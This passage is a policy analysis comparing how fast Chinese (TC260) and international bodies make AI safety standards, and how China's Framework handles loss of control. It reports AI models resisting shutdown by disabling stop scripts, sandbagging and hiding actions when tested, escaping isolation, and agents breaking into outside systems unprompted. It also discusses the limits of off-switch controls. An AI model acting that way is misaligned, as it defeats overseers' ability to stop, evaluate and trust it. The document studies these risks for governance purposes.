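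BSI, the British standards body, warns in its edition of ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2024), that complying with the standard does not exempt a company from its legal obligations. If a legislature wanted to limit loss of control, citing ISO/IEC 42001 would oblige developers to have risk criteria, but the legislature would still have to set the limit itself or name someone else to set it.

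## How fast each side makes standards

TC260 issues guidance quickly. It should also be faster at producing standards, because a regulator can start and steer its projects, while eight countries can defeat a draft in an international committee. But its lead is smaller when full national standards are compared with international ones, and China's first mandatory standard on AI agents is not due until the end of 2027.

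### What to compare with what

TC260-003, the technical document on generative AI, took 4.6 months from first public draft to release. An ISO standard can take two or three years, but the two times aren't directly comparable, because TC260 can release such a document itself, while an ISO standard must pass votes by national bodies. ISO standards are better compared with Chinese national standards (GB or GB/T), and the Framework and the practice guides with industry reports and company policies.

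The choice of start and end points affects the comparison just as much. The count could start at a project's formal approval, its first public draft or the close of comments, and these can be more than a year apart. A Chinese national standard also has two possible end dates, because the state issues it some months before it takes effect, whereas companies can use an ISO standard from the day it is published.

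Which side is faster can depend on whether the count ends when the Chinese standard is issued or when it takes effect. GB/T 45654-2025, China's national standard on generative AI, took 9.1 months from the close of comments to issue. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, took 11.5 months from the close of British comments to publication. But the Chinese standard took effect 15.3 months after comments closed, so ISO was faster by that measure.

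The table gives the main intervals, with a month counted as 30.4 days.

| Document | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260-003 | First draft, 11 October 2023 | Release, 29 February 2024 | 4.6 |
| TC260-003 | Close of comments, 25 October 2023 | Release, 29 February 2024 | 4.2 |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Call for drafters, 4 March 2024 | Issue, 25 April 2025 | 13.7 |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Public draft, 17 May 2024 | Issue, 25 April 2025 | 11.3 |
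| GB/T 45654-2025 | Close of comments, 22 July 2024 | Issue, 25 April 2025 | 9.1 |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Issue, 25 April 2025 | Entry into force, 1 November 2025 | 6.2 |
| GB 45438-2025 (labelling) | Issue, 28 February 2025 | Entry into force, 1 September 2025 | 6.1 |
| Mandatory standard on AI agents | Project plan, 27 June 2026 | Due, December 2027 | 18 (planned) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Close of British comments, 2 January 2023 | Publication, 18 December 2023 | 11.5 |
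| ISO/IEC 42102 (AI taxonomy) | Registration, 23 August 2023 | Still unfinished, December 2024 | More than 15 |

### From first draft to national standard in China

TC260 published its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* on its website on 11 October 2023. The public had two weeks to comment, according to Digital Policy Alert. The finished document, TC260-003, is dated 29 February 2024, though SESEC's *China's Latest Progress on National Standards for Generative AI Security* gives its release date as 4 March.

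Public work on turning the document into a national standard began immediately. On 4 March, TC260 invited organisations to help with the drafting (Digital Policy Alert, *Announced Call for Participation in Standard Compilation for Generative AI Services*). On 28 April, its secretariat held a session to recruit companies for pilot trials of this and two related standards. The draft for comment followed on 17 May, according to CSET, and the comment period ran until 22 July (Geopolitechs, 2024, *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*).

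The state issued the standard on 25 April 2025. CSET notes that TC260 uploaded the text to its website only on 30 June, about four months before the standard took effect on 1 November. The standard came out 18.5 months after the first draft of TC260-003 and took effect 24.7 months after that draft. Companies that wanted to launch a chatbot faced the requirements much sooner, because officials could use TC260-003 in the filing procedure from early 2024.

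The labelling rules followed a similar path. In its October 2023 draft, TC260 already told providers to follow its 2023 practice guide on labelling AI-generated content. The state issued the mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, on 28 February 2025, so the guide preceded it by at least 16.6 months. Companies then had six months to comply.

In a 2021 outline for China's standards system, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council set a target of cutting the average time to make a national standard to 18 months or less by 2025. GB/T 45654-2025 took 13.7 months from the call for drafters, which suggests that it met the target, although the official figure would be longer if the project was approved before that call.

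China increased its output of national standards in 2025, issuing 4,929, according to Xinhua's *China's issuance of national standards up 56 pct in 2025* (2026). The increase does not prove that each standard took less time to make, since a country can also issue more standards by starting more projects at once.

Counts of standards are an equally poor way to compare China with SC 42. China had nearly 200 "key" AI standards by August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), while ANSI (2023) reported that SC 42 had published 21 by December 2023. The dates are more than two and a half years apart, and the Chinese total covers the whole AI sector, so the difference doesn't measure how quickly either side addresses safety.

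### SC 42's timetable

Before ISO rewrote its procedures in 2026, its committees could choose a development track of 18, 24 or 36 months from project approval to publication. China's 18-month target for its average national standard matches the shortest of these tracks.

In the last year of work on ISO/IEC 42001, revising the text after comments took about three times as long as everything that followed, including the final vote. AI Standards Hub, a British website that follows AI standards, told its readers to send comments on the enquiry draft by 2 January 2023. The final draft from ISO/IEC is dated 22 September, almost nine months later. National bodies then voted for eight weeks, and ISO/IEC (2023) published the standard on 18 December.

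ISO/IEC 42001 was also late, appearing 3.7 months after the publication due date of 26 August 2023 listed in a catalogue entry. If that date came from one of the three tracks, the project began between August 2020 and February 2022 and took between 22 and 40 months. This is a rough estimate, because committees can revise their target dates during a project.

ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, came out in February 2023, ten months before ISO/IEC 42001. The European edition of ISO/IEC 23894 followed in 2024. Adoption by another standards body can therefore add to the wait, even after the technical work is finished.

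Standards on less contentious subjects can also be slow to develop. ISO/IEC registered its project for ISO/IEC 42102, a taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities, on 23 August 2023, seven weeks before TC260 published its first draft on generative AI. The taxonomy was still in development in December 2024. By then TC260 had released TC260-003, converted it into a draft national standard and finished the public consultation. A taxonomy sets no limits for developers to resist, so conflict over safety is unlikely to explain the delay. More plausible causes are the long gaps between meetings and the reliance on volunteers who have other jobs.

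The European Union has had more trouble producing standards on time. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards that companies could use to comply with the EU's AI Act, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. The two bodies missed it, and in October 2025 they agreed to shorten their procedures so that the main texts would be ready by the end of 2026. The risk management standard described in the previous section is still a draft.

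### Where the Chinese lead comes from

GB/T 45654-2025 took 2.4 months less than ISO/IEC 42001 to go from the close of comments to publication. ISO's eight-week final vote could account for most of the difference. This is one pair of standards on different subjects, so the exact gap means little, but the comparison does not support the idea that China turns a draft into a full standard several times faster than SC 42 once comments close.

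The difference between two Chinese documents on the same subject is larger. TC260-003 took 4.2 months after comments closed, less than half as long as the national standard that grew out of it. Most of the apparent Chinese speed in this case came from using a lighter type of document. TC260-003 also helped the national standard's drafters, who started with a text that officials and companies had already used. SC 42 had no comparable AI document in force when it began work on ISO/IEC 42001, which may explain why the full projects seem to differ in length more than their final stages do.

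The Framework adds to the impression of speed. TC260 released version 1.0 in September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 (GMT8 Press, *"Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework" 2.0 released*, 2025), and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. In a television interview on the new version, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called this "small steps, fast pace" (*xiaobu kuaipao*). No national standard goes through three editions in two years under the procedures that SAC or ISO prescribes.

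Industry can match that pace, though, when its documents carry as little force. Anthropic published its first company safety framework on 19 September 2023, about three weeks before TC260's first draft on generative AI and a year before version 1.0 of the Framework. In July 2025, two months before version 2.0, China Unicom, Huawei, Baidu and nine other organisations published a white paper on AI safety governance. A developer can write its own policy faster than a committee can because it needs no one else's agreement.

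TC260's distinctive advantage is that a quickly written document can take effect through the filing procedure before it becomes a formal standard, as TC260-003 did within five months of its first draft. The Frontier Model Forum could publish a report just as quickly, but no regulator would be ready to use it.

### Autonomous agents as a test of responsiveness

The spread of AI agents in 2026 is a better test of how standards bodies react to a new danger than average drafting times are, because several organisations had to respond to the same development at about the same time.

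OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a user's computer, spread rapidly in China early in the year. The industry ministry warned about some versions through its vulnerability database on 5 February, according to AI Safety in China. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team described further risks, including hidden instructions on web pages that could make an agent leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", whose title plays on the program's lobster mascot.

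TC260 created WG9, its AI working group, on 20 March. On 4 April it published six priorities for 2026, including agent safety. It also released a draft practice guide on installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw. About two months passed between the first official warning and TC260's own work on the problem.

Later that spring TC260 published a 90-page report on AI agents, which AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises. The report identifies 11 threats, proposes eight new standards and prioritises six of them for the next one to two years. A basic security framework is first on the list, and other planned subjects include security testing, connections between agents and the classification of agent applications. Most of the threats are practical, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but the report also recommends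 limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

TC260 responded quickly, but Chinese bodies were already drafting a national standard on agent security frameworks and an industry standard on connecting models to outside tools before OpenClaw became popular. Industry also moved quickly, with thirteen Chinese companies signing safety commitments on agents in early February, around the time of the first government warning and before TC260 announced its priorities.

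The American standards institute NIST also acted within weeks. It launched an initiative on agent standards on 17 February, with comments on agent security due by 9 March and comments on agent identity due by 2 April (NIST, 2026). TC260 was therefore no faster than NIST in the first stage. By late spring, TC260 had gone further, with a list of proposed standards and a draft guide that users could apply, while NIST had planned listening sessions from April to help it choose projects.

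Eight Chinese guidance documents on how agents identify, find and communicate with one another took a different route. 马爱平 reports in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* that SAMR and SAC approved them. They have the code GB/Z, which marks national technical guidance. The lead drafter was the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which had launched a joint initiative on agent protocols in the summer of 2025. These documents would help agents work together, which companies want for commercial reasons, so their quick approval is only weak evidence that a limit on agents would be approved as quickly.

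The first mandatory standard on agent security has a much longer schedule. SAC (国家标准委, 2026) added the project to its plan in a notice on 27 June 2026 and allowed 18 months, the longest period for any of the 29 mandatory standards in the notice. The standard for electric wheelchairs has eight months, and the one for heated tobacco products has 16. If the drafters finish on time, the agent security standard will be ready in late December 2027, almost 23 months after the first OpenClaw warning. Companies may then have a transition period before they must comply.

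The international timetable for agents is similar. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that also sets standards, plans to finish *Security evaluation methods for Artificial Intelligence agent* in December 2027, the same month China expects to complete a binding standard. The ITU document is only a technical report, which contains no requirements, and its supporters are all Chinese: China Telecom, China Mobile, CAICT and the phone maker Vivo. Completing a binding standard in the same month is a real advantage for the state-directed system, though the wait is still long given how fast AI develops.

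#### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity exercise. No one had instructed it to, according to 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026). Framework 3.0 came out between six and eleven weeks later with a special column on AI systems that carry out cyberattacks autonomously and a separate risk management framework for agents.

The incident plausibly influenced the column, but this is an inference from the timing and the subject. TC260 had released both earlier versions in September, so version 3.0 would probably have appeared then anyway. The committee had also made agent safety a priority three months before the breach. But two months is long enough to add a column to a document that needs neither SAC approval nor a formal vote. A draft from before July that lacked the column would settle the question.

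Even without a causal link, the yearly cycle gave TC260 an early chance to address such behaviour. The United Nations scientific panel on AI published its first brief, which reviewed the incident, on 21 September, a week after Framework 3.0. The panel assesses evidence and does not write standards, so its brief shows only that an international expert body could also react within about two months.

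A second case shows how much all these bodies depend on what developers disclose. In June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website for health insurance statistics without authorisation. OpenAI notified the Australian authorities on 10 September, and the prime minister announced the incident on 23 September, after Framework 3.0 had come out. TC260 could hardly have learned from the incident in time for the framework, however quickly it worked.

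### What speed costs

The main objection to quick standards is that few people have time to improve them. TC260 allowed 14 days for comments on its first generative AI draft, compared with 66 days for the later national standard. Two weeks may be enough for a large company whose lawyers follow the committee's work, but a university group would have little chance of finishing an experiment on one of the proposed tests.

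The October 2023 draft contained rules that needed more thought. It required generated content to contain no errors, which no developer of a language model could guarantee. By February 2024, TC260 had changed the rule to require providers to use technical measures to reduce errors. The draft also barred providers from using unfiled foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can build on), even for research and development. The final document applied this restriction only to providers that offered services based on another company's model.

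Supporters of early guidance can cite these same changes, since TC260 corrected both rules within five months, before either had become part of a national standard. Companies could then try the requirements, and the pilot trials in spring 2024 gave the drafters another chance to find mistakes. Waiting for complete agreement might have produced a better first version, but officials would have had no common text for their assessments in the meantime.

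Frequent revision can also remove a useful provision. The October draft of TC260-003 had no warning about deceptive and self-copying AI in its general provisions. TC260 later added one, but eleven weeks after that it published a draft national standard with no such warning in its main chapters. A developer that had begun preparing for these risks could reasonably have wondered whether the work still mattered to regulators.

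Early guidance is quick to produce partly because vague wording, like that of the warning, postpones the hardest part of the work. A committee can agree in weeks that developers should "exercise caution", because it doesn't have to decide what a dangerous result looks like or how to test for it. A catastrophic-risk line requires those decisions, and they take longer.

Slow procedures do not solve that problem, since SC 42 took much longer over ISO/IEC 42001 and still left the limits to each organisation. Leaving them open may help that standard last longer, because a duty to set and review risk criteria still makes sense when models improve. A numerical limit goes out of date more easily. If new tools double the number of self-copying tasks a model can complete, a threshold or test from two years earlier may no longer measure the danger. A body that sets such limits needs to revise them quickly,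 and TC260 has shown it can revise guidance every year.

Correcting a standard later is safer when the first limit was too strict than when it was too loose. If TC260 first set its limit on self-copying too low, developers would lose some months of work before the next version, but a model might copy itself beyond its developer's control before TC260 corrected a limit that was too high.

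## What the Chinese Framework says about loss of control

TC260 has changed its account of loss of control with each edition of the Framework. In 2024 it treated loss of control as a future possibility. By September 2026 it was describing models that had refused to shut down and writing that AI had begun to accelerate its own development. The same edition makes innovation the first priority, so people who think officials are truly alarmed and people who doubt it can both find support in the text.

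| Version | Where loss of control appears | What might go wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Among the ethical risks of using AI | AI becomes self-aware and escapes human control | Emergency controls for AI in key sectors |
| 2.0 (2025) | In the discussion of catastrophic risks and at the top of an appendix on trustworthy AI | People lose the final say over advanced systems | Human control at critical stages, circuit breakers, "one-click control" |
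| 3.0 (2026) | In the preface, the principles and all three classes of risk | Models improve themselves, deceive testers, resist shutdown or attack outside systems | Laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

### Version 1.0: a risk for the future

TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 to carry out the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to the English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). It divided the risks of AI into those inherent in the technology and those that come from using it, and listed loss of control in the second group as one of several ethical risks. In the extreme case, which Geopolitechs highlights in comparing the first two versions, an AI would become self-aware and escape human control. TC260 also mentioned systems that acquire outside resources, copy themselves and seek power.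 The closest it came to a countermeasure was advice to equip AI in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, with emergency controls.

The Framework's starting point, self-awareness, was unhelpful because a model can resist being switched off without being conscious, if switching it off would keep it from finishing a task. There is also no accepted test for self-awareness, whereas a laboratory can check whether a model copies its own files. The Framework's advice on key sectors did not cover the possibility that a model might first escape control on its developer's own computers. Even so, AI Safety in China credited the document with a "substantial treatment" of the risks from the most advanced AI. Scientists who met in Beijing six months earlier had taken the danger of self-copying seriously enough to propose a red line against it.

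### Version 2.0: weapons, open models and an off switch

A year later TC260 added a third class, derivative risks, for wider effects such as those on jobs and ethics. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng describes the change in *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (China Daily, 2026).

Sheehan and Singer found that version 2.0 discussed catastrophic risks in more depth, including those from weapons. TC260 warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here the phrase refers to misuse, in which dangerous knowledge reaches the wrong people, rather than to losing control of an AI system. TC260 feared that extremists could obtain this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. One countermeasure was to keep sensitive material out of the training data.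 That would not be enough on its own, since a model with a search tool could still find the material elsewhere.

Version 2.0 also contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. TC260 was concerned that a flaw in one such model would spread to the products built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". It proposed stronger assessment of flaws that spread this way, a remedy Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

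On loss of control in the stricter sense, a new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI begins by calling for a human control system at critical stages, so that people make the final decision. The matching countermeasures were the circuit breakers mentioned earlier and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Both work only if somebody in charge can reach the system. The developer of a downloadable model cannot switch off copies on other people's computers, so one-click control offers little protection against the open-model risks that TC260 just described.

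TC260 also introduced a scheme for grading risks by a system's level of intelligence, the nature of its application and the scale of its use. Sector regulators are supposed to adapt it to their own fields. TC260 keeps essentially the same three factors in the second principle of version 3.0, which also has an appendix on grading.

These factors suit a medical chatbot better than an experimental model. When a laboratory has just trained its most capable model, only ten engineers might use it, and it may have no particular application yet. The model would rank high for intelligence and very low for scale. If one high factor is enough for the top grade, the model will get close attention before anyone outside the laboratory uses it. If assessors average the factors, it may rank below a popular translation app, even though it is much more likely to escape its developer's control.

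Sheehan and Singer read the changes in version 2.0 as an attempt to consider large-scale risks before they emerge, but they did not think the Communist Party's main concern had changed. Control over politically sensitive content had been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and they expected it to stay prominent among the document's nearly thirty risks. In a Chinese explainer, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, gave the new material more weight, counting the discussion of extreme risks among the most important updates because it brought existential risks into policy. Sheehan and Singer also note that the party has its own reason to care about loss of control, since an AI outside human control would also be outside the party's control.

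### Version 3.0: reported behaviour

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that over the previous year models became better at planning long tasks, remembering long contexts and reasoning, and that AI moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It then discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which speeds up the next round. TC260 writes that AI has already shown a self-accelerating tendency of this kind, and that it is uncertain whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what people can foresee and control.

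TC260 presents the acceleration as something that has begun. This is stronger than the "may show" in the summary printed with *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), a newspaper column that urges both countries to slow the AI race. But TC260 then says only that the matter needs attention and vigilance.

The entry on models that depart from expected behaviour is more specific. To finish a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safety protections. It may also deceive its testers, hide its real abilities and refuse instructions. A box beside the entry gives reported cases. When a user told them to shut down, some models altered or disabled the script meant to stop them and carried on working. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.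 Some also tried to raise their test scores by breaking out of isolation and into real outside systems.

Testers can observe these behaviours, unlike self-awareness. The behaviours also weaken the remedies in version 2.0. One-click control is of little use if the model can rewrite the program behind the button, so the switch has to be somewhere the model cannot reach, such as a separate device that cuts the power. Hidden abilities would also distort risk grading, because a model that underperforms on purpose looks less intelligent than it is. TC260 accepts that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable and systems harder for people to control or interrupt.

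TC260 attributes the cases in the box to industry reports, names no developer and gives no rates, so a reader cannot tell whether they are rare laboratory results or common faults. But several incidents were public by then or soon afterwards. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published just before the Xi-Trump summit in September, reports that OpenAI's models also hacked OpenAI itself during the July break-in at Hugging Face. It also lists Anthropic models that compromised three other organisations, and says that Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations. With a Chinese model involved, Chinese officials could no longer treat the problem as an American one.

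TC260 attributes part of the danger to training that fails to instill safety rules in a model. It finds weaknesses in both closed and open models. A closed model's developer designs the safety mechanisms alone, and outsiders have difficulty auditing them. Users may remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms, and the developer cannot repair every copy at once. Here TC260 openly acknowledges this difficulty, which one-click control in version 2.0 left unsolved.

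A separate entry covers autonomous cyberattacks, which TC260 distinguishes from attacks that a person orders in plain language. In an autonomous attack, an agent with a legitimate task oversteps the rules while pursuing it, forms an intention to attack on its own and carries out the attack. In a severe case, this could cause widespread incidents without warning. According to the accompanying box, an error in the agent's reasoning can turn directly into a real attack when the agent has access to networks, programs and files, and the limits on its behaviour, its isolation and the monitoring are all too weak. A developer could check each of these conditions before letting an agent start work.

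Loss of control therefore appears in all three classes of risk in version 3.0. Resistance to shutdown is listed under the inherent risks of models, autonomous attack under the risks of application, and escape from human control under derivative risks. But not every use of *shikong* (失控, "out of control") refers to this danger. In the entry on robots, one machine that goes out of control may disrupt a whole warehouse or a swarm of drones, and the cause could be an ordinary fault. The four entries on the safety of AI agents, which cover permissions, planning, tools and memory, are likewise mostly about errors and interference by attackers. Agents also have their own appendix on risk management, which is the longest of the three appendices and takes up nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese half of the document.

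### Innovation first, humans in control

In the one-sentence introduction to the principles, TC260 makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (*diyi yaowu*), but it also gives development and safety equal weight and describes preventing safety risks as the starting point and goal of its approach. Near the end of the sentence, TC260 calls for research on consensus guidelines for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

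The Framework calls for researching guidelines, which falls well short of adopting them, and it doesn't specify who would have to agree for there to be "consensus". Foreign governments are probably included, since the fifth principle refers to building international consensus on governance. If China waited for their agreement before setting a limit, it would give up the main advantage of state direction, and a minority of countries could block the limit, as they can block a text in SC 42.

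The first principle tells officials to be tolerant of new research and applications and to leave room for trial and error. It also tells them to hold a safety "bottom line" and act promptly on risks to people's rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. The fifth principle describes agents going out of control as a prominent risk and requires AI to always remain under human control.

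These principles can conflict. If a developer found that its new model disabled the shutdown script in two trials out of a hundred, the fifth principle would seem to rule out a release, because the model would not always be under control. But officials might allow a supervised trial under the first principle, and the developer could cite the priority on innovation to argue for one. The words "bottom line" suggest that control should take precedence in an extreme case, but the five principles do not define such a case.

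Wen argues in China Daily that the level of precaution should depend on the specific risks that people identify as innovation proceeds, and rejects a fixed balance between safety and innovation. This approach works for a fault that appears early and that engineers can repair, but less well for a model that hides its abilities from testers, because the developer may discover the risk only after the precautions were needed. Sheehan and Singer, writing after version 2.0 appeared, judged that China gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice.

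Companies are supposed to try out products under official supervision in regulatory sandboxes, as well as in the closed sandboxes that engineers use for tests. The fifth principle adds a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

Two people whose organisations helped to draft version 3.0, according to Xinhua's release notice, explained the approach to testing in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described tests that change as the technology does and a three-layer assessment in which companies assess themselves, outside organisations verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said China still needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and of the strength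 of safety guardrails. Neither mentioned testing whether a model resists shutdown, though guardrail tests could be extended to cover it.

### Official concern or summit diplomacy

Version 3.0 came out ten days before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026. On the day of the release, China's foreign ministry responded sharply to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. Lim (2026) calls the response "telling" in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*. Lee (2026) writes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the ministry dismissed the idea of slowing the most advanced development as "fearmongering".

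A Chinese committee warned that humans might lose control of AI on the same day that a Chinese ministry rejected calls for restraint. The two positions are compatible, because TC260 wants monitoring and emergency response while development continues. But the government's refusal to consider slowing down gives some reason to doubt how worried it is.

Version 3.0 could therefore be read as preparation for the summit. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Xi urged at the White House that AI remain "under human control", and the fifth principle ends with the same demand. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence, with the next meeting by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither agreed to slow anything down. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China was also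 courting other countries with open-source AI. That gave China a commercial reason to look like a careful supplier. A non-binding document could serve these diplomatic and commercial aims without placing any obligation on Chinese developers. The fourth principle is openly diplomatic, promoting the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, as an authoritative platform for international cooperation.

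However, the release date is weak evidence for this reading because TC260 issues the Framework every September. It presented the last two versions during China's annual Cybersecurity Week. Sheehan and Singer used the choice of event to argue that version 2.0 was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. China could have presented it at the United Nations a week later but took a different initiative there. They also noted signs of an international audience, such as the official English translation. Version 3.0 was likewise launched at a domestic event, with an English text in the same volume.

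TC260 almost certainly took the wording of its fifth principle from a speech by Xi. At a world AI forum in July 2026, he warned that people must keep improving measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by an American institute that studies catastrophic AI risk, quotes his call for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The fifth principle lists the same four elements in the same order and then, like Xi, calls for strengthening security and preventing abuse.

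The borrowing shows that the party's top leaders share the concern, which matters to officials deciding what to work on. It is weak evidence that TC260 reached its own technical judgement, and the same language was useful in Washington. The box on disabled shutdown scripts is stronger evidence of technical concern, because Chinese diplomats hardly needed that much detail. The regulator had also raised the subject elsewhere. Four days before the release, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* ran an issue headlined "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks".

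Other Chinese institutions are divided. The World Internet Conference, an organisation close to the CAC, proposed international emergency protocols that could include suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. The issue of *AI Safety in China* that covered this proposal also reported that a state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). According to an interview in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* (May 2026), AI safety has risen much higher on the government's agenda, but officials have not made up their minds about it, which could explain these mixed signs. Version 3.0 fits that description well, since TC260 describes the danger in detail but leaves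 the guidelines on catastrophe to future research.

The warnings continued after the September summit. On 16 November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, said that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called the warning the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The article may reflect only the journal's own view. It also appeared three days before Xi and Trump met again, in Shenzhen, so diplomacy could be part of the explanation here too.

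## Whether Chinese standards contain a working limit

TC260's Framework 3.0 describes models that resist shutdown, but tests and required responses would fit more naturally in TC260's more detailed documents. Some of these call for an off switch or a suspension of service, and a planned standard could keep unsafe agents off the market. But none appears to contain a complete limit on loss of control, because none specifies a test result for self-copying or shutdown resistance that would require a developer to stop.

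### The July 2026 grading draft

On 15 July 2026, TC260's secretariat published a draft national standard for classifying and grading the security of AI applications. According to China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026), developers and operators would use it to assess their own systems. They would classify an application by its scenario (such as finance or health care), its task (producing content, supporting a person's decision or controlling something autonomously) and its intelligence, which includes how far it acts on its own.

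The three do not include scale of use, which TC260 counts in the Framework. Without it, the experimental model discussed earlier would no longer look safer at this step merely because it has only ten users. Scale may still matter at the next step, where a fault in a widely used product would do more harm.

The assessor then considers how likely and how severe each harm would be, and chooses one of five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. Where the results differ, the strictest level applies.

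The length of the public comment period is unclear. China Briefing gives a deadline of 13 September 2027 and remarks that the consultation is unusually long, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* gives the same date. The year is probably a mistake. National standards are normally open for comment for at least 60 days, and 60 days from 15 July 2026 is 13 September 2026, which matches the reported day and month. If the deadline was in 2026, comments closed the day before TC260 released Framework 3.0. If 2027 is right, China is very unlikely to finish the standard before the end of that year.

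### Grading an agent for a power grid

Suppose a company builds an agent to run a province's power grid. The agent forecasts demand, orders power stations to change their output, and switches lines on and off without an engineer approving each step. Its scenario is critical infrastructure, its task is autonomous control, and its intelligence is high because it plans and acts alone.

The assessor now goes through the five domains. The ratings below are hypothetical, with 1 for low and 5 for extraordinarily major.

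| Domain | What might go wrong | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | An attacker steals the agent's password and sends false commands | 4 |
| Information | The agent leaks records of households' electricity use | 2 |
| Physical world | The agent overloads a line and blacks out the province | 5 |
| Cognition and derivative risks | Engineers forget how to run the grid by hand | 3 |
| Ethics | In a shortage, the agent always cuts off the same districts first | 2 |

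The agent is rated extraordinarily major because of the possible blackout. Averaging the five numbers would give 3.2, or relatively serious, so the strictest-level rule prevents mild risks from offsetting a grave one. The rating still depends on judgement. A second assessor might think a blackout so improbable that it deserved only a 3, which would lower the agent to major, the same level as the stolen password.

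This problem is worse for loss of control, which has no long record like the one power companies have for blackouts. An assessor who treated the lack of past cases as proof of low probability could give a possible catastrophe a mid-level grade.

If the agent disabled its shutdown script in two out of 100 trials, its grade would stay the same because it is already at the top. A second agent that could also black out the province would be graded extraordinarily major too, even if it always stopped on command, because the grade measures only how much damage an agent could do.

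China Briefing describes a method for sorting applications and mentions no level that forbids deployment.

### What follows from a high grade

TC260's January 2026 draft practice guide on AI applications attaches some requirements to the same five levels. An organisation grades its planned application and then assesses the safety maturity of every party that will build or run it. Each party's maturity level has to be at least as high as the application's level. If the power company has a maturity level of 3 and its agent is at level 5, the company has to raise its maturity or hand the job to a more mature operator.

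If no operator in China had reached level 5, this rule would keep the agent off the grid for a while. But the rule tests the organisation, not the agent, so a company with excellent procedures could satisfy it while running an agent that sometimes failed to stop when told to.

TC260 also tells operators to plan for one-click takeover, a return to an earlier software version and emergency shutdown, so that people keep final control. The guide also provides for switching to a backup, which helps because shutting down a grid agent could itself cause a blackout. Machines that interact physically with people should have an easy-to-use manual off switch in case they go out of control.

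The organisation tests the application before deploying it. If the results fall slightly short of the safety it had planned, it adjusts the model and tests again. If they fall far short, it returns to the design stage. An application that never passed would never be deployed, which is the closest TC260's guide comes to a required response. However, the organisation largely decides what counts as a pass, much as it would under ISO/IEC 42001. The listed tests cover generated content, collisions and jerky movement by physical devices, and the reliability of important decisions, but not whether a system stops when told to.

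Both drafts deal with applications, which TC260 defines in the January guide as AI in use in a particular setting. A model that a laboratory is still testing might not count as one, even if it could already copy its own files.

### Emergencies after the fact

TC260's September 2025 emergency response guide mainly covers what companies should do after their AI systems have gone wrong, but it also covers preparation. According to AI Safety in China, the incidents fall into three types: harmful or illegal content, data breaches and tampering, and cyberattacks, including attacks that alter a model. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) count ten categories in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, which TC260 took from an existing national standard on security incidents. The three types are probably a broader grouping of these ten categories.

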